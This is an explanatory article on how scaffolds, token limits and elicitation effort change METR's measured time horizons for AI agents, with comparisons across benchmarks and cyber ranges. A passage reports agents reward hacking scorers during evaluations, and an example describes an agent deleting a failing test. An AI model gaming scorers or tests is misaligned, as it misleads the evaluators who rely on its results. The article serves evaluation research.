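# How scaffolds, compute budgets and elicitation effort change the measured time horizons of AI agents

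## What does a time horizon measure, and where does the agent's setup enter?

A time horizon measures an AI agent's ability in human working time. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous autonomous abilities, introduced the measure in March 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tested models from six years of development in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They found that the best horizon had doubled about every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. METR has since relied on time horizons when judging whether a new model could automate AI research or sustain itself outside human control.

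A language model only produces text. To work on a two-hour software task, it needs a program called a scaffold, which gives it the task, runs the commands it writes, returns the output, and repeats this until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. The limit is usually on tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The agent's setup consists of the scaffold, the tools, the limits, the number of attempts, and the work that goes into getting good performance (elicitation). Kwa and colleagues use "agent" for a model plus a scaffold. Strictly speaking, the time horizon belongs to the agent, but people nearly always quote it as the model's. Whether this is misleading depends on how much the horizon changes when the same model is given a different setup.

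The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent can also complete some tasks longer than its horizon. For example, o3 solved several tasks that take people more than four hours.

### How METR arrives at the number

METR's first task suite, TH1, has 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between one and thirty seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 come mostly from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and security problems that take from one minute to 30 hours. The last seven are research-engineering problems from the RE-Bench benchmark, all rated at eight hours. The successor suite, TH1.1, from January 2026, has 228 tasks.

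For most tasks, METR pays professionals with about five years of experience on average to do the work under broadly the same conditions as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. These people know the field but not the project. When contractors worked on issues from METR's own code repository, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it, so a "two-hour task" means two hours for a competent newcomer. The lengths of long tasks are also less reliable than those of short ones, because METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that it rates at eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. These weaknesses affect the task lengths, which are the same for every agent.

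The setup enters at the next step. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, staff first run a new model on a small development set, separate from the scored tasks, to avoid tuning the agent to the test. At this stage they choose a scaffold, either one of METR's own or a commercial product such as Claude Code or Codex, and fix the causes of spurious failures, which come from a technical fault or a missing tool rather than a lack of ability. For unreleased models, METR also relies on the developer. Before its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI told METR that it had shared any elicitation technique known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify this independently.

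For the main test, METR then runs the agent six independent times on each task (the 2025 paper used about eight runs), with a token limit and a time limit on each run. Afterwards, METR checks whether the token budget was large enough. It recalculates the horizon at different token counts, treating every run still unfinished at a given count as a failure, and looks for a plateau where more tokens no longer raise the horizon noticeably.

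Reviewers also look for reward hacking, where the agent gets a passing score by exploiting the scorer or the environment. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, people read them, and confirmed cheating counts as failure. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs and reviewers confirmed cheating in 14. Counting those 14 as failures cut the horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. With newer models, the treatment of cheating can determine the result. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success, and considered neither figure robust. METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so the setup may affect the horizon through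 this step too.

### From success rates to hours

Every run ends as a pass or a fail. (Where a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at roughly human performance.) METR then fits a curve to each agent's results:

probability of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is a slope. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero, so the agent has a 50% chance of success when t equals h. Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure) by β. METR's formula uses natural logarithms for the times too; using base 2 only changes the units of β to "per doubling". The fitted h and β are the values that make the observed passes and fails most probable, with less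 weight given to tasks that have many similar tasks in the suite.

The value of t comes from people, and h and β are estimated from the agent's passes and fails. Anything in the setup that changes those results therefore affects h and β, and the formula has no term that separates the setup's effect from the model's.

For example, METR gives GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes on TH1. The two horizons are log₂(137/26), or about 2.40, doublings apart. The log-odds of success are 0 at 50% and ln 4, or about 1.386, at 80%, where the odds are four to one. The slope is therefore 1.386/2.40, or about 0.58 per doubling of task length.

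Suppose a better setup doubled the horizon from 137 to 274 minutes without changing the slope. A 137-minute task would then be one doubling below the horizon, so the agent's probability of success on it would rise from 50% to σ(0.58), or about 64%. Conversely, if the slope stays the same, a setup change that raises success on 137-minute tasks from 50% to 64% doubles the horizon. The same slope can be used to convert other changes in success rate into changes in the horizon.

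| Success on 137-minute tasks after the change | Horizon multiplied by | New 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.8 | about 110 minutes |
| 55% | 1.3 | about 175 minutes |
| 60% | 1.6 | about 225 minutes |
| 64% | 2.0 | about 275 minutes |
| 70% | 2.8 | about 380 minutes |
| 75% | 3.7 | about 510 minutes |

Fourteen percentage points is not a large gain. METR reports that on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third, always failed on around a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A fix that made it always succeed on one in seven of those tasks, where it had always failed before, would be enough, provided that success rates on shorter and longer tasks rose correspondingly.

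That proviso is the weak point of the conversion. GPT-5's figures on TH1 predate a correction of March 2026. Until then METR's fitting code contained a penalty term that made all the curves somewhat too shallow, as METR (2026) explained in an analysis of its modelling assumptions. If GPT-5's slope were really 0.7, doubling the horizon would take 67% success and not 64%. Slopes also differ between models. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the corrected figures are about 12 hours at 50% and, by implication, about 70 minutes at 80%. That is a slope of only 0.41, at which 60% success suffices for a doubling. Some of this variation is probably noise, because a single slope shared by all models predicted held-out tasks better than separate slopes did. I would therefore be wrong to

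 treat 64% as more than a rule of thumb.

A change that helps only at one end of the scale can lower an agent's measured 50% horizon, because the whole curve is fitted with just two parameters. METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this made the results strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled. The fitted curve had become steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Among the models METR checked, only Opus 4.6 lost a substantial part of its horizon this way, probably because its horizon is closest to the upper limit of the task suite. For agents near that limit, a scaffold that only removes silly errors on easy tasks could make the agent look worse.

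The published interval for GPT-5 on TH1 runs from 68 to 281 minutes, about a factor of two either side of the 137-minute estimate. With the slope held at 0.58, that corresponds to a success rate of 36% to 65% on 137-minute tasks. METR computes the interval by resampling task families, tasks and runs from one setup, so it doesn't include the uncertainty added by the choice of scaffold. This is true even though a setup change that doubled the horizon would land just inside the upper end. The choice of tasks also matters a good deal. On TH1.1, METR estimates GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes, with an interval from 117 to 480.

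The published interval is too wide for comparing two setups on the same tasks. Both agents face the same easy and hard problems, so much of the uncertainty cancels, and a task-by-task comparison can detect differences too small to see from the published intervals.

### The setup as a confounder

A confounder is a factor that affects the measured result and varies along with the thing being compared, so its effect can be mistaken for the effect of that thing. The agent's setup is an obvious candidate in a chart of time horizons against release dates. In the original study, Kwa and colleagues spent two to three engineer-weeks each on eliciting o1 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and gave the other models the same scaffolding with at most minor changes. METR (2026) measured Claude Opus 4.5 with one scaffold and 8 million tokens per attempt, and GPT-5 with a different scaffold and 16 million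 tokens.

The effect on the trend depends on whether the setup lowers every model's horizon by the same factor. If it does, the trend line is too low, but its slope, and therefore the doubling time, is correct. This is a level bias. Broken tasks seem to have this effect. When METR excluded seven problematic tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, an increase of about 28%, and GPT-5's rose by about the same percentage. The size of the correction is doubtful because METR had looked for faults only among failed runs, but the correction barely changed the two models' relative horizons.

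If the factor changes from one model generation to the next, the measured trend is biased too. Suppose the true horizon doubles every seven months, or four times in 28 months. If the setup brings out only half of the first model's achievable horizon but all of the last one's, the measured horizon will double five times, or once every 5.6 months. If the last model is the under-elicited one instead, the measured horizon will double three times, or once every 9.3 months.

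Changing the agent's setup can alter the measured growth in time horizons, as happened slightly when METR moved from its own testing platform, Vivaria, to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. On the TH1 tasks, GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and o3's from 94 to 78, and both models' task scores were significantly higher on Vivaria. METR attributes this to the models being somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts. Opus 4.5's horizon barely changed, from 289 to 270 minutes. With the same models and tasks, the time horizon therefore doubled 5.0 times between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5 on Vivaria and 5.5 times on Inspect. The half-doubling difference is little cause for concern, particularly as the differences between platforms nearly disappeared when METR repeated the comparison on the new task suite.

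Giving every model the same setup may not make the comparison fair. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with one of METR's default scaffolds and GPT-5 did better with the other, so using either scaffold for both models would have favoured one of them.

For long-range forecasts, bias in the trend matters much more than bias in the level. Starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, Kwa and colleagues calculated that agents would reach a horizon of one month of human work about 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving the starting horizon would delay that by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years. Bias in the level matters more when deciding whether a particular model is dangerous today. The slope of the trend helps little with that decision, and a measured horizon that is half the true one could put the model on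 the wrong side of a threshold.

### Three quantities an evaluator may want

Whether a setup is biased depends on what it is supposed to measure. An evaluator may want to know the best a model can do with good tools, generous limits and skilled elicitation. This is the relevant quantity for catastrophic risk, since a determined user or the developer may put in that effort. The difference between this best performance and the measured result is the elicitation gap. A researcher studying the workplace would instead want to know what a typical user gets from an ordinary product with default settings and no weeks of tuning. A buyer choosing between an agent and an employee needs to know what the model does at a stated cost. A test with a plain scaffold and a small budget could badly understate the model's best performance and still be about right for what a typical user gets.

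METR tries to measure the best a model can do. It chooses the scaffold to bring out capability, checks that the agent had enough tokens, and describes its robustness checks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a guard against dramatically underestimating the model. Its tasks involve no user, whereas people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and check the work along the way. The measurement is not defined by cost. In the 2025 study, more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged, at an assumed $143.61 an hour. Kwa and colleagues took this as a sign that there was room to use more computation on each task.

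A measurement that aims for an agent's maximum performance may fall short of it. Kwa and colleagues called their results "a reasonable lower bound" because they had put only limited effort into elicitation. METR's later checks suggest that a large shortfall is less likely for the models it has examined closely, but a few weeks of work on a new model cannot rule out a better setup.

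## How much does the choice of scaffold change the result?

METR takes most of its measurements with two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. OpenAI and Anthropic have tuned the scaffolds in their coding products, Codex and Claude Code, for their own models. If these products get much more out of a model than METR's scaffolds do, the published horizons are too low. METR has looked for such an advantage several times without finding one. Its tests would probably have detected a very large advantage but could have missed a moderate one.

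### How the four scaffolds run a model

ReAct is the basic scaffold loop in which the model, at each step, writes some reasoning and then chooses one action, such as a shell command. The scaffold runs the action, adds the output to the history, and sends the history back to the model. Kwa and colleagues used a closely related scaffold, Modular, for most models in the original study. Modular gives the model Python and Bash, and has very simple rules for keeping the history short enough for the model to read.

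Triframe uses more computation on each action than ReAct does. In the version that Kwa and colleagues used for o1, the model first writes a plan, then proposes three actions that follow the plan and, for variety, three that ignore it. The model scores each proposal twice on a scale from −2 to 2, and the scaffold runs the one with the highest average. Suppose a test fails because a library is missing, and the model's first idea is to delete the test. ReAct would delete it immediately, whereas Triframe would do so only if that action scored higher than the other five. METR developed Triframe for OpenAI's early reasoning models, which seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to feedback.

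Codex is a single loop like ReAct, with a more sophisticated file-editing tool and much more elaborate instructions. It works in turns. A turn starts with a request from the user, can contain dozens of model calls and tool runs, and ends when the model writes a message to the user (Vaughan, 2026, *The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained*). The prompt grows with the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, a model could make hundreds of tool calls in one turn and exhaust its context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call. The scaffold therefore has to manage the history, commonly by compaction, which replaces the earlier part with a summary.

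Claude Code also has a simple main loop, but the model can start subagents, which are separate instances that search the code or plan the next steps. Like Codex, it instructs the model to keep a to-do list on long tasks, and it compacts the history automatically. These features require a lot of text. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every model call, compared with about 800 for mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is Bash.

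### METR's comparison with Claude Code and Codex

In February 2026, METR tested two commercial scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, on its new task suite. It ran Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and GPT-5 with Codex, having already measured horizons for Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. Each model initially had the same token budget with both scaffolds. METR connected the commercial scaffolds to Inspect through existing wrappers, adding retries for requests that timed out and messages showing the agent how many tokens it had left. Where a commercial scaffold did much worse than METR's own, staff checked the transcripts for technical faults. The scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored those runs.

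METR compared the horizons with a bootstrap, redrawing the data at random many times and recalculating both horizons each time. For Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, almost an even split. For GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. That leans towards Triframe, but if the two scaffolds were equally good, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 29% of the time.

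Mistakes seen in the transcripts may explain why the commercial scaffolds had no clear advantage. GPT-5 with Codex often ended its runs with a short report to a nonexistent user, offering for example to commit the changes to git. Opus 4.5 with Claude Code sometimes stuck to its plan for too long. In one run it made a four-step plan, recognised only at the fourth step that the solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In multiple runs of another task, which limited the number of queries to a function, it used most of them in an automated script that did not print the results. A user watching the screen could have caught some of these mistakes early.

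The comparison has several weaknesses, most of which favour METR's scaffolds. METR compared each commercial scaffold with whichever of two general ones had worked better for that model in preliminary measurements, which was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. METR also considered its wrappers "rough around the edges" and thought that extra instructions not to give up early could make the agents moderately better. It tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version OpenAI had adapted for Codex, although it doubted that switching would more than double the horizon. A shortage of tokens is less likely to explain the result, since quadrupling the token budget for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code barely changed its preliminary horizon.

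### How large an advantage the comparison could have missed

An even split in the bootstrap samples can mean that two scaffolds are equally good or that the test is too noisy to detect a difference. The published intervals for the two models give a rough idea of the noise.

On TH1.1, METR gives Opus 4.5 a 95% interval from 170 to 729 minutes, which spans log₂(729/170), or 2.10 doublings. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error is 0.54 doublings. For GPT-5, the same calculation gives 0.52. If both scaffolds have the same standard error s, the standard error of the difference between them is

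s × √(2(1 − ρ))

ρ is the correlation between the two errors. It should be well above zero, because both scaffolds were tested on the same tasks with the same model. METR describes the uncertainty in its measurements as highly correlated even between different models. The exact value of ρ is unknown, so the table shows three possibilities. Its second and third columns give the upper ends of 95% intervals, derived from the bootstrap percentages assuming the errors are normally distributed on the log scale.

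| Correlation of errors | Opus 4.5: largest advantage of Claude Code | GPT-5: largest advantage of Codex | Difference that such a test detects four times in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 times | 1.6 times | about 4 times |
| 0.75 | 1.7 times | 1.3 times | about 2 times |
| 0.9 | 1.4 times | 1.2 times | about 1.6 times |

A correlation of 0.75 is a reasonable guess. With it, Claude Code could have made Opus 4.5's horizon up to 1.7 times as long without a detectable difference in the comparison. That increase equals about 100 days of progress at the post-2023 doubling time of 131 days that METR found on TH1.1. The limit for Codex is lower because the result already favoured Triframe. Both limits apply only to tasks like METR's and to the scaffolds as METR had connected them.

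### Cases where the setup lowered the horizon

Three months before this comparison, METR had tried Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The model's estimated time horizon was under an hour with Codex and 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's main scaffold. A simple scaffold with automatic compaction also seemed to do worse than the main one. For infrastructure reasons, METR could not run the scaffolds on exactly the same tasks, but it expected the task sets to be reasonably comparable. It suspected that Codex was designed for somewhat different workflows, and noted that the compaction scaffold had been developed much less.

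A factor of at least 2.7 is large, but it may not measure Codex's quality. Part of it could come from the different tasks, and part from the way METR connected Codex to them. In one comparison that Liu and Han cite, the same scaffold's score rose from 19.1% to 73.4% when a full adapter to the benchmark replaced a minimal one. The February result for GPT-5, which used a newer version of Codex, also makes a general disadvantage of this size less plausible. With a correlation of 0.75, that result would imply a shortfall of at most about 2.2 times. The November test is therefore decent evidence that using Codex would not have produced a much longer measured horizon, but it provides little evidence that Codex makes models perform worse.

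METR's move from Vivaria to Inspect is a different kind of test because it changed both the platform and the scaffolds, which on Vivaria had mostly been Modular and Triframe. METR compared five models' scores task by task with paired t-tests, which detected the drops for GPT-4o and o3 described earlier. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose the most, from 122 minutes on Vivaria to 164 on Inspect, but its task scores did not differ significantly. The intervals for its two time horizons, 56 to 247 minutes and 71 to 437, overlap substantially.

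A single model's measured horizon can therefore change by a third without good evidence that the setup caused it, while a paired test can detect a real effect behind a smaller change, such as o3's. On the new task suite, however, METR measured nearly the same horizon for o3 in both setups, 116 minutes on Vivaria and 119 on Inspect, possibly because it had rewritten or removed some tasks with confusing descriptions, on which a scaffold's prompts may make more difference. METR did not repeat the comparison for Sonnet 4.5 on the new suite.

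### Results from other benchmarks

The closest parallel to METR's comparison is an experiment by Liu and Han, published in October 2026. They ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real software repositories, using Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and the open-source coding agent OpenCode. As a control, they also reran many combinations with nothing changed, because a model that fails a task once may pass it on another run with the same scaffold.

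On the 45 hardest problems, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. Changing the model altered 26%. Liu and Han also ran four of the models on the 447 easier problems. There, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, a plain loop much like ReAct, differed by an average of 0.2 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. This agrees with METR's result for Opus 4.5 and is far more precise, but it is an average over four models.

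The limits are looser for individual models. Eight of the twelve differences between two scaffolds on the larger set were within five points. Around an 80% pass rate, five points correspond to a factor of about 1.5 in the horizon, assuming the slope of 0.58 implied by GPT-5's horizons on TH1. Some pairings showed clear effects. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other scaffolds by eight to nine points, probably because Claude Code prompted the model to continue when a response reached the output limit and OpenCode did not. Thirty-four OpenCode runs ended at that limit, and all but one failed. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest problems, although the two were less than two points apart on the larger set.

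*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports much larger differences. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that need web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace compared ReAct with two more structured scaffolds. One was loosely modelled on Triframe and gave the model separate planning, acting and rating roles, while the other made it write a complete plan before acting. On the harder of two levels, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy rose from 56% with ReAct to 84% with the three-role scaffold. GPT-5.5's accuracy at that level varied by only six points across scaffolds.

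The 28-point gap probably overstates the scaffold's effect. It excludes runs affected by a fault in Anthropic's interface, which mainly affected the structured scaffolds. Counting those runs as failures halves the gap to 14 points, and if the fault affected harder questions more often, excluding the runs inflates the gap. Starace also gave ReAct different tools from the other scaffolds, with a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. The structured scaffolds had identical tools and produced nearly equal gains over ReAct for Opus, 1.20 and 1.29 in log-odds, so the tools may account for much of the apparent effect of planning or rating. Starace also switched off the models' reasoning mode, which could make explicit planning by the scaffold more useful than it is for the reasoning models that METR tests.

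In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) tested three scaffolds with each of two models on only 50 tasks, and found differences of zero to eight points between scaffolds running the same model. They also cite Opus 4.5's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, which were 52.1% with one scaffold and 57.8% with another. At GPT-5's slope, that difference would change the horizon by a factor of about 1.3, which METR could easily have missed when it compared Claude Code and ReAct. In Vats and Golev's own experiment, tokens per solved task differed by a factor of about 40 between scaffolds, so giving two scaffolds the same token budget does not necessarily make the comparison fair.

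### Did METR miss the progress of late 2025?

Some critics argue that METR's chart misses an important part of recent progress, because much of the practical improvement between the spring and the end of 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex rather than from better models. Many users described a step change in November 2025, when Opus 4.5 arrived together with a major update to Claude Code. OpenAI and Anthropic put great effort into these products and tune them for their own models, so it seems implausible that general-purpose scaffolds like ReAct and Triframe, which METR's chart is based on, could match them. If they can't, the chart understates what the best available agents can do.

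METR replies that it has tested this and found no large difference. Besides the experiments described above, it tried Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025 and later with Opus 4, and saw no major improvement over its own scaffolds. This doesn't surprise METR, because people mostly use such products interactively, while its agents work alone. People probably also use the products for different tasks from METR's.

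Both sides may be partly right, because a scaffold's features may help interactive use more than autonomous use. A to-do list lets a user see where the work is going, and a closing report gives the user a chance to correct it. These features can make a programmer much more productive without helping an agent that works alone. If so, the critics are right about practical progress but wrong to infer that the measured autonomous horizon is too low. No user took part in METR's tests, so the tests do not measure how much the products improved interactive work.

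Users' impressions of November 2025 cannot be used to separate the tool's effect from the model's either, because both changed at once. A better test is to hold the model constant and change the version of the tool. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in a release of Claude Code from a year earlier, and its score on the 45 hardest problems was within one task of its score in the current release. They also cite a study in which 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold brought no significant gain with a fixed model, while token use nearly doubled. These results count against the idea that product updates sharply raised autonomous performance. They are not decisive, because 45 tasks are too few to reliably detect a difference of several points, and a 2026 model may no longer need scaffolding that helped a 2025 model.

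The critics have a stronger case for doubting that METR's result applies to all models. METR has reported tests of commercial scaffolds for only five models, and described the earliest tests as initial experiments. Liu and Han found that the effect of a scaffold depends on the model, as did Starace, so a null result for Opus 4.5 is weak evidence about its successors. By June 2026, OpenAI was giving outside assessors a guide to setting up Codex, which could remove some of the problems with wrappers. METR received the guide for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, but published no separate horizon for that model with Codex.

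*Claw-Eval* (2026) avoids using commercial products as the standard scaffold because they change between releases, which makes scores impossible to reproduce, and because the scores reflect the product's engineering as well as the model. These are good reasons to use a fixed scaffold when comparing models. They apply less strongly to METR, which wants the best performance a model can reach and already chooses scaffolds model by model.

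On present evidence, METR's chart is unlikely to have missed a several-fold increase in autonomous horizons because of its scaffolds, though an increase of 1.5 times for a particular model is quite possible. The largest uncertainty is about very long tasks, where compaction and subagents should help most. Only 3 of the 45 hardest problems that Liu and Han used take a person more than four hours. With Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of 45 mini-SWE-agent runs ended because the history had outgrown the context window, but the scaffolds with compaction failed most of those tasks too. A stronger model might have made better use of compaction, particularly on work that takes a person several days.

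## How do token limits shorten the measured horizon?

Long tasks need more tokens than short ones, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. Evaluators normally count a run that reaches the limit as a failure, so running out of tokens on a ten-hour task lowers the measured horizon as much as being unable to do the task. On cyber tasks from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a budget 20 times as large made the horizon about seven times as long, but in METR's checks on software tasks, larger budgets made little difference.

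### Why agents use millions of tokens

Token budgets usually count the whole history each time the scaffold resends it to the model. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history. The tenth call contains 10,000 tokens and the hundredth contains 100,000, so total token use grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A budget of 2.5 million tokens lasts about 70 steps.

Once the history fills the context window, a larger budget is useless unless compaction condenses the history into a summary. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, triggered compaction at 130,000 tokens. In the example above, the agent reaches that point after 130 steps and about 8.5 million tokens. If the summary is short, every further 130 steps use about another 8.5 million tokens, and 50 million tokens last for about 770 steps. Raising the budget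 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, therefore gives the agent about 11 times as many steps. However, a summary can leave out something that matters later, such as an approach that has already failed.

### Counting unfinished runs as failures

As in METR's plateau check, an evaluator can estimate an agent's performance at every budget up to the limit from a single set of runs. For each run, McFadyen and colleagues recorded the final score s and the token count κ at which the agent first reached it. The run's credited score at a smaller budget b is then

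S(b) = s if κ ≤ b, and 0 otherwise.

On a pass-or-fail task, the average of S(b) over all runs is the success rate at budget b. Plotting this average against b gives the capability curve. To get a time horizon for budget b, the evaluator fits the usual logistic curve to the success rates at that budget. This is called token censoring, since the evaluator uses the same runs but counts every success that came after b tokens as a failure.

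In a hypothetical example, an agent attempts a 15-minute task and a four-hour task ten times each. It completes the short task nine times, always within a million tokens, so its success rate on that task is 90% at any larger budget. It completes the long task eight times, after 1.5, 2, 4, 6, 9, 14, 22 and 40 million tokens, so its success rate on that task is 20% with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, 50% with 10 million and 80% with 50 million. These results put the agent's 80% horizon at around four hours with the largest budget, but far lower with the smallest.

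Cutting a run short after the fact can understate how well an agent would do with a small budget, because an agent that knows it has few tokens left can hurry and submit what it has. METR reminds its agents to submit when they are close to running out, and for some models this makes the score jump at the very end of the curve. With a smaller budget the reminder would have come earlier, so the left part of such a curve is probably too low, which exaggerates how much the extra tokens helped.

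### AISI's results on cyber tasks

AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks consists of capture-the-flag problems, in which the agent must break into a system or decode a file to find a hidden string. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that when agents got up to 50 million tokens per attempt, with compaction, their success rate rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget went from 10 to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, which had mostly lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes.

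With a 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and never more than $60. At $10 a run, repetition brings the total to about $3,550 per model for five attempts at each of 71 tasks.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* later converted such results into 80% time horizons. For one recent model, raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens raised the horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. At the current frontier, the same increase raised it from roughly 2 hours to 14. Over this 20-fold increase, each doubling of the budget made the horizon about 1.5 to 1.6 times as long on average. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons on these tasks double every 4.7 months. At that rate, the increase from 2 to 14 hours equals about 13 months of progress.

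Both horizons come from token-censored success rates, so the 2.5-million-token figures may be somewhat lower than a real test with that budget would have produced, because the agent could have hurried to finish within the limit. This is unlikely to explain most of a seven-fold difference, since hurrying does not help much if the agent has not yet found the flag.

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, by AISI's latest estimate. No model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who had stopped every run at 10 million would have concluded that no model could do it.

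Earlier models made partial progress on the same range. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no plateau. McFadyen and colleagues tested a partly different set of models on this range and found plateaus for the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have got stuck early, while Mythos Preview completed most of the steps and had little left to gain.

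### Benchmarks where more tokens bring little

McFadyen and colleagues also tested whether the pattern holds outside cybersecurity. They ran six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, on five benchmarks with the same ReAct-style scaffold. Each model attempted each task ten times. In five attempts, the model received feedback on whether its answer was correct, and in the other five it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. In both conditions the model could resubmit up to 999 times, but the run ended early if another model judged three answers in a row to be equivalent.

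For each benchmark, they compared the score at their own token limit with the score at the budget that evaluators typically use. Where typical budgets vary, they used the largest. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their results.

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Tested budget | Gain in points | Budget multiplied by | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 1.4 | 9.2 |
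| SWE-Bench Pro (software repositories) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 10 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 78 | 6.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 625 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues measured small gains on the two software benchmarks and conclude that raising budgets beyond typical levels would help little there. But the budgets rose by very different factors across benchmarks. TerminalBench gained only 1.3 points because its budget rose by only 40%. Its gain per tenfold increase in budget was close to FrontierMath's, although this comparison makes the doubtful assumption that the curve would keep its slope over a much wider range than they tested. FrontierMath's figure is also imprecise, because it comes from 12 problems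 and varied by about 11 points between models.

Performance on SWE-Bench Pro seems to have levelled off, but only after a large amount of computation. AISI reports that going from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. A one-million-token limit would therefore have missed much of the improvement on SWE-Bench Pro, while a limit of 16 million would have missed almost none. HealthBench is the only clear case where the token limit hardly matters. All six models plateaued within 16,000 tokens. Its tasks depend on medical judgement, and the model has no tools to check its answer.

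The reasons runs ended support this reading. Without feedback on correctness, 92% of the SWE-Bench Pro runs ended because the model kept giving the same answer, and 8% used up the budget. More tokens would not have helped the 92% unless something had also made the model try a different approach. On TerminalBench, 34% of the runs used up the budget.

McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as still rising if its slope at the limit is at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By this standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten on the cyber suite at 50 million. But the standard is low, because near a 50% success rate, with GPT-5's slope of 0.58, a curve could meet it even if ten times as many tokens lengthened the horizon by only about 5%. AISI's horizon estimates are much stronger evidence that token limits matter on cyber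 tasks.

### METR's plateaus

METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget in any evaluation up to then, because the scaffold used more tokens per action with OpenAI's interface, which could not return several candidate actions from one call. The agent generally used its tokens productively, but those beyond 5 million had a modest effect. METR concluded that this model and the others in the comparison were unlikely to benefit from larger budgets.

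The check on Opus 4.5 with Claude Code is more informative, because the curve was still rising when the run reached its limit of 8 million tokens. METR worried that the agent had too few tokens and was rushing to submit work near the end, so it tested a budget four times as large, 32 million tokens. The preliminary horizon barely changed. A curve that is still rising at the limit is a reason to test a larger budget, but the larger budget may not give a longer horizon.

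### Why AISI and METR get different results

AISI noted in March 2026 that METR's results might mean that scaling at large budgets does not extend to all software tasks. The two sets of tests also differ in several other ways, some of which can be partly ruled out as explanations.

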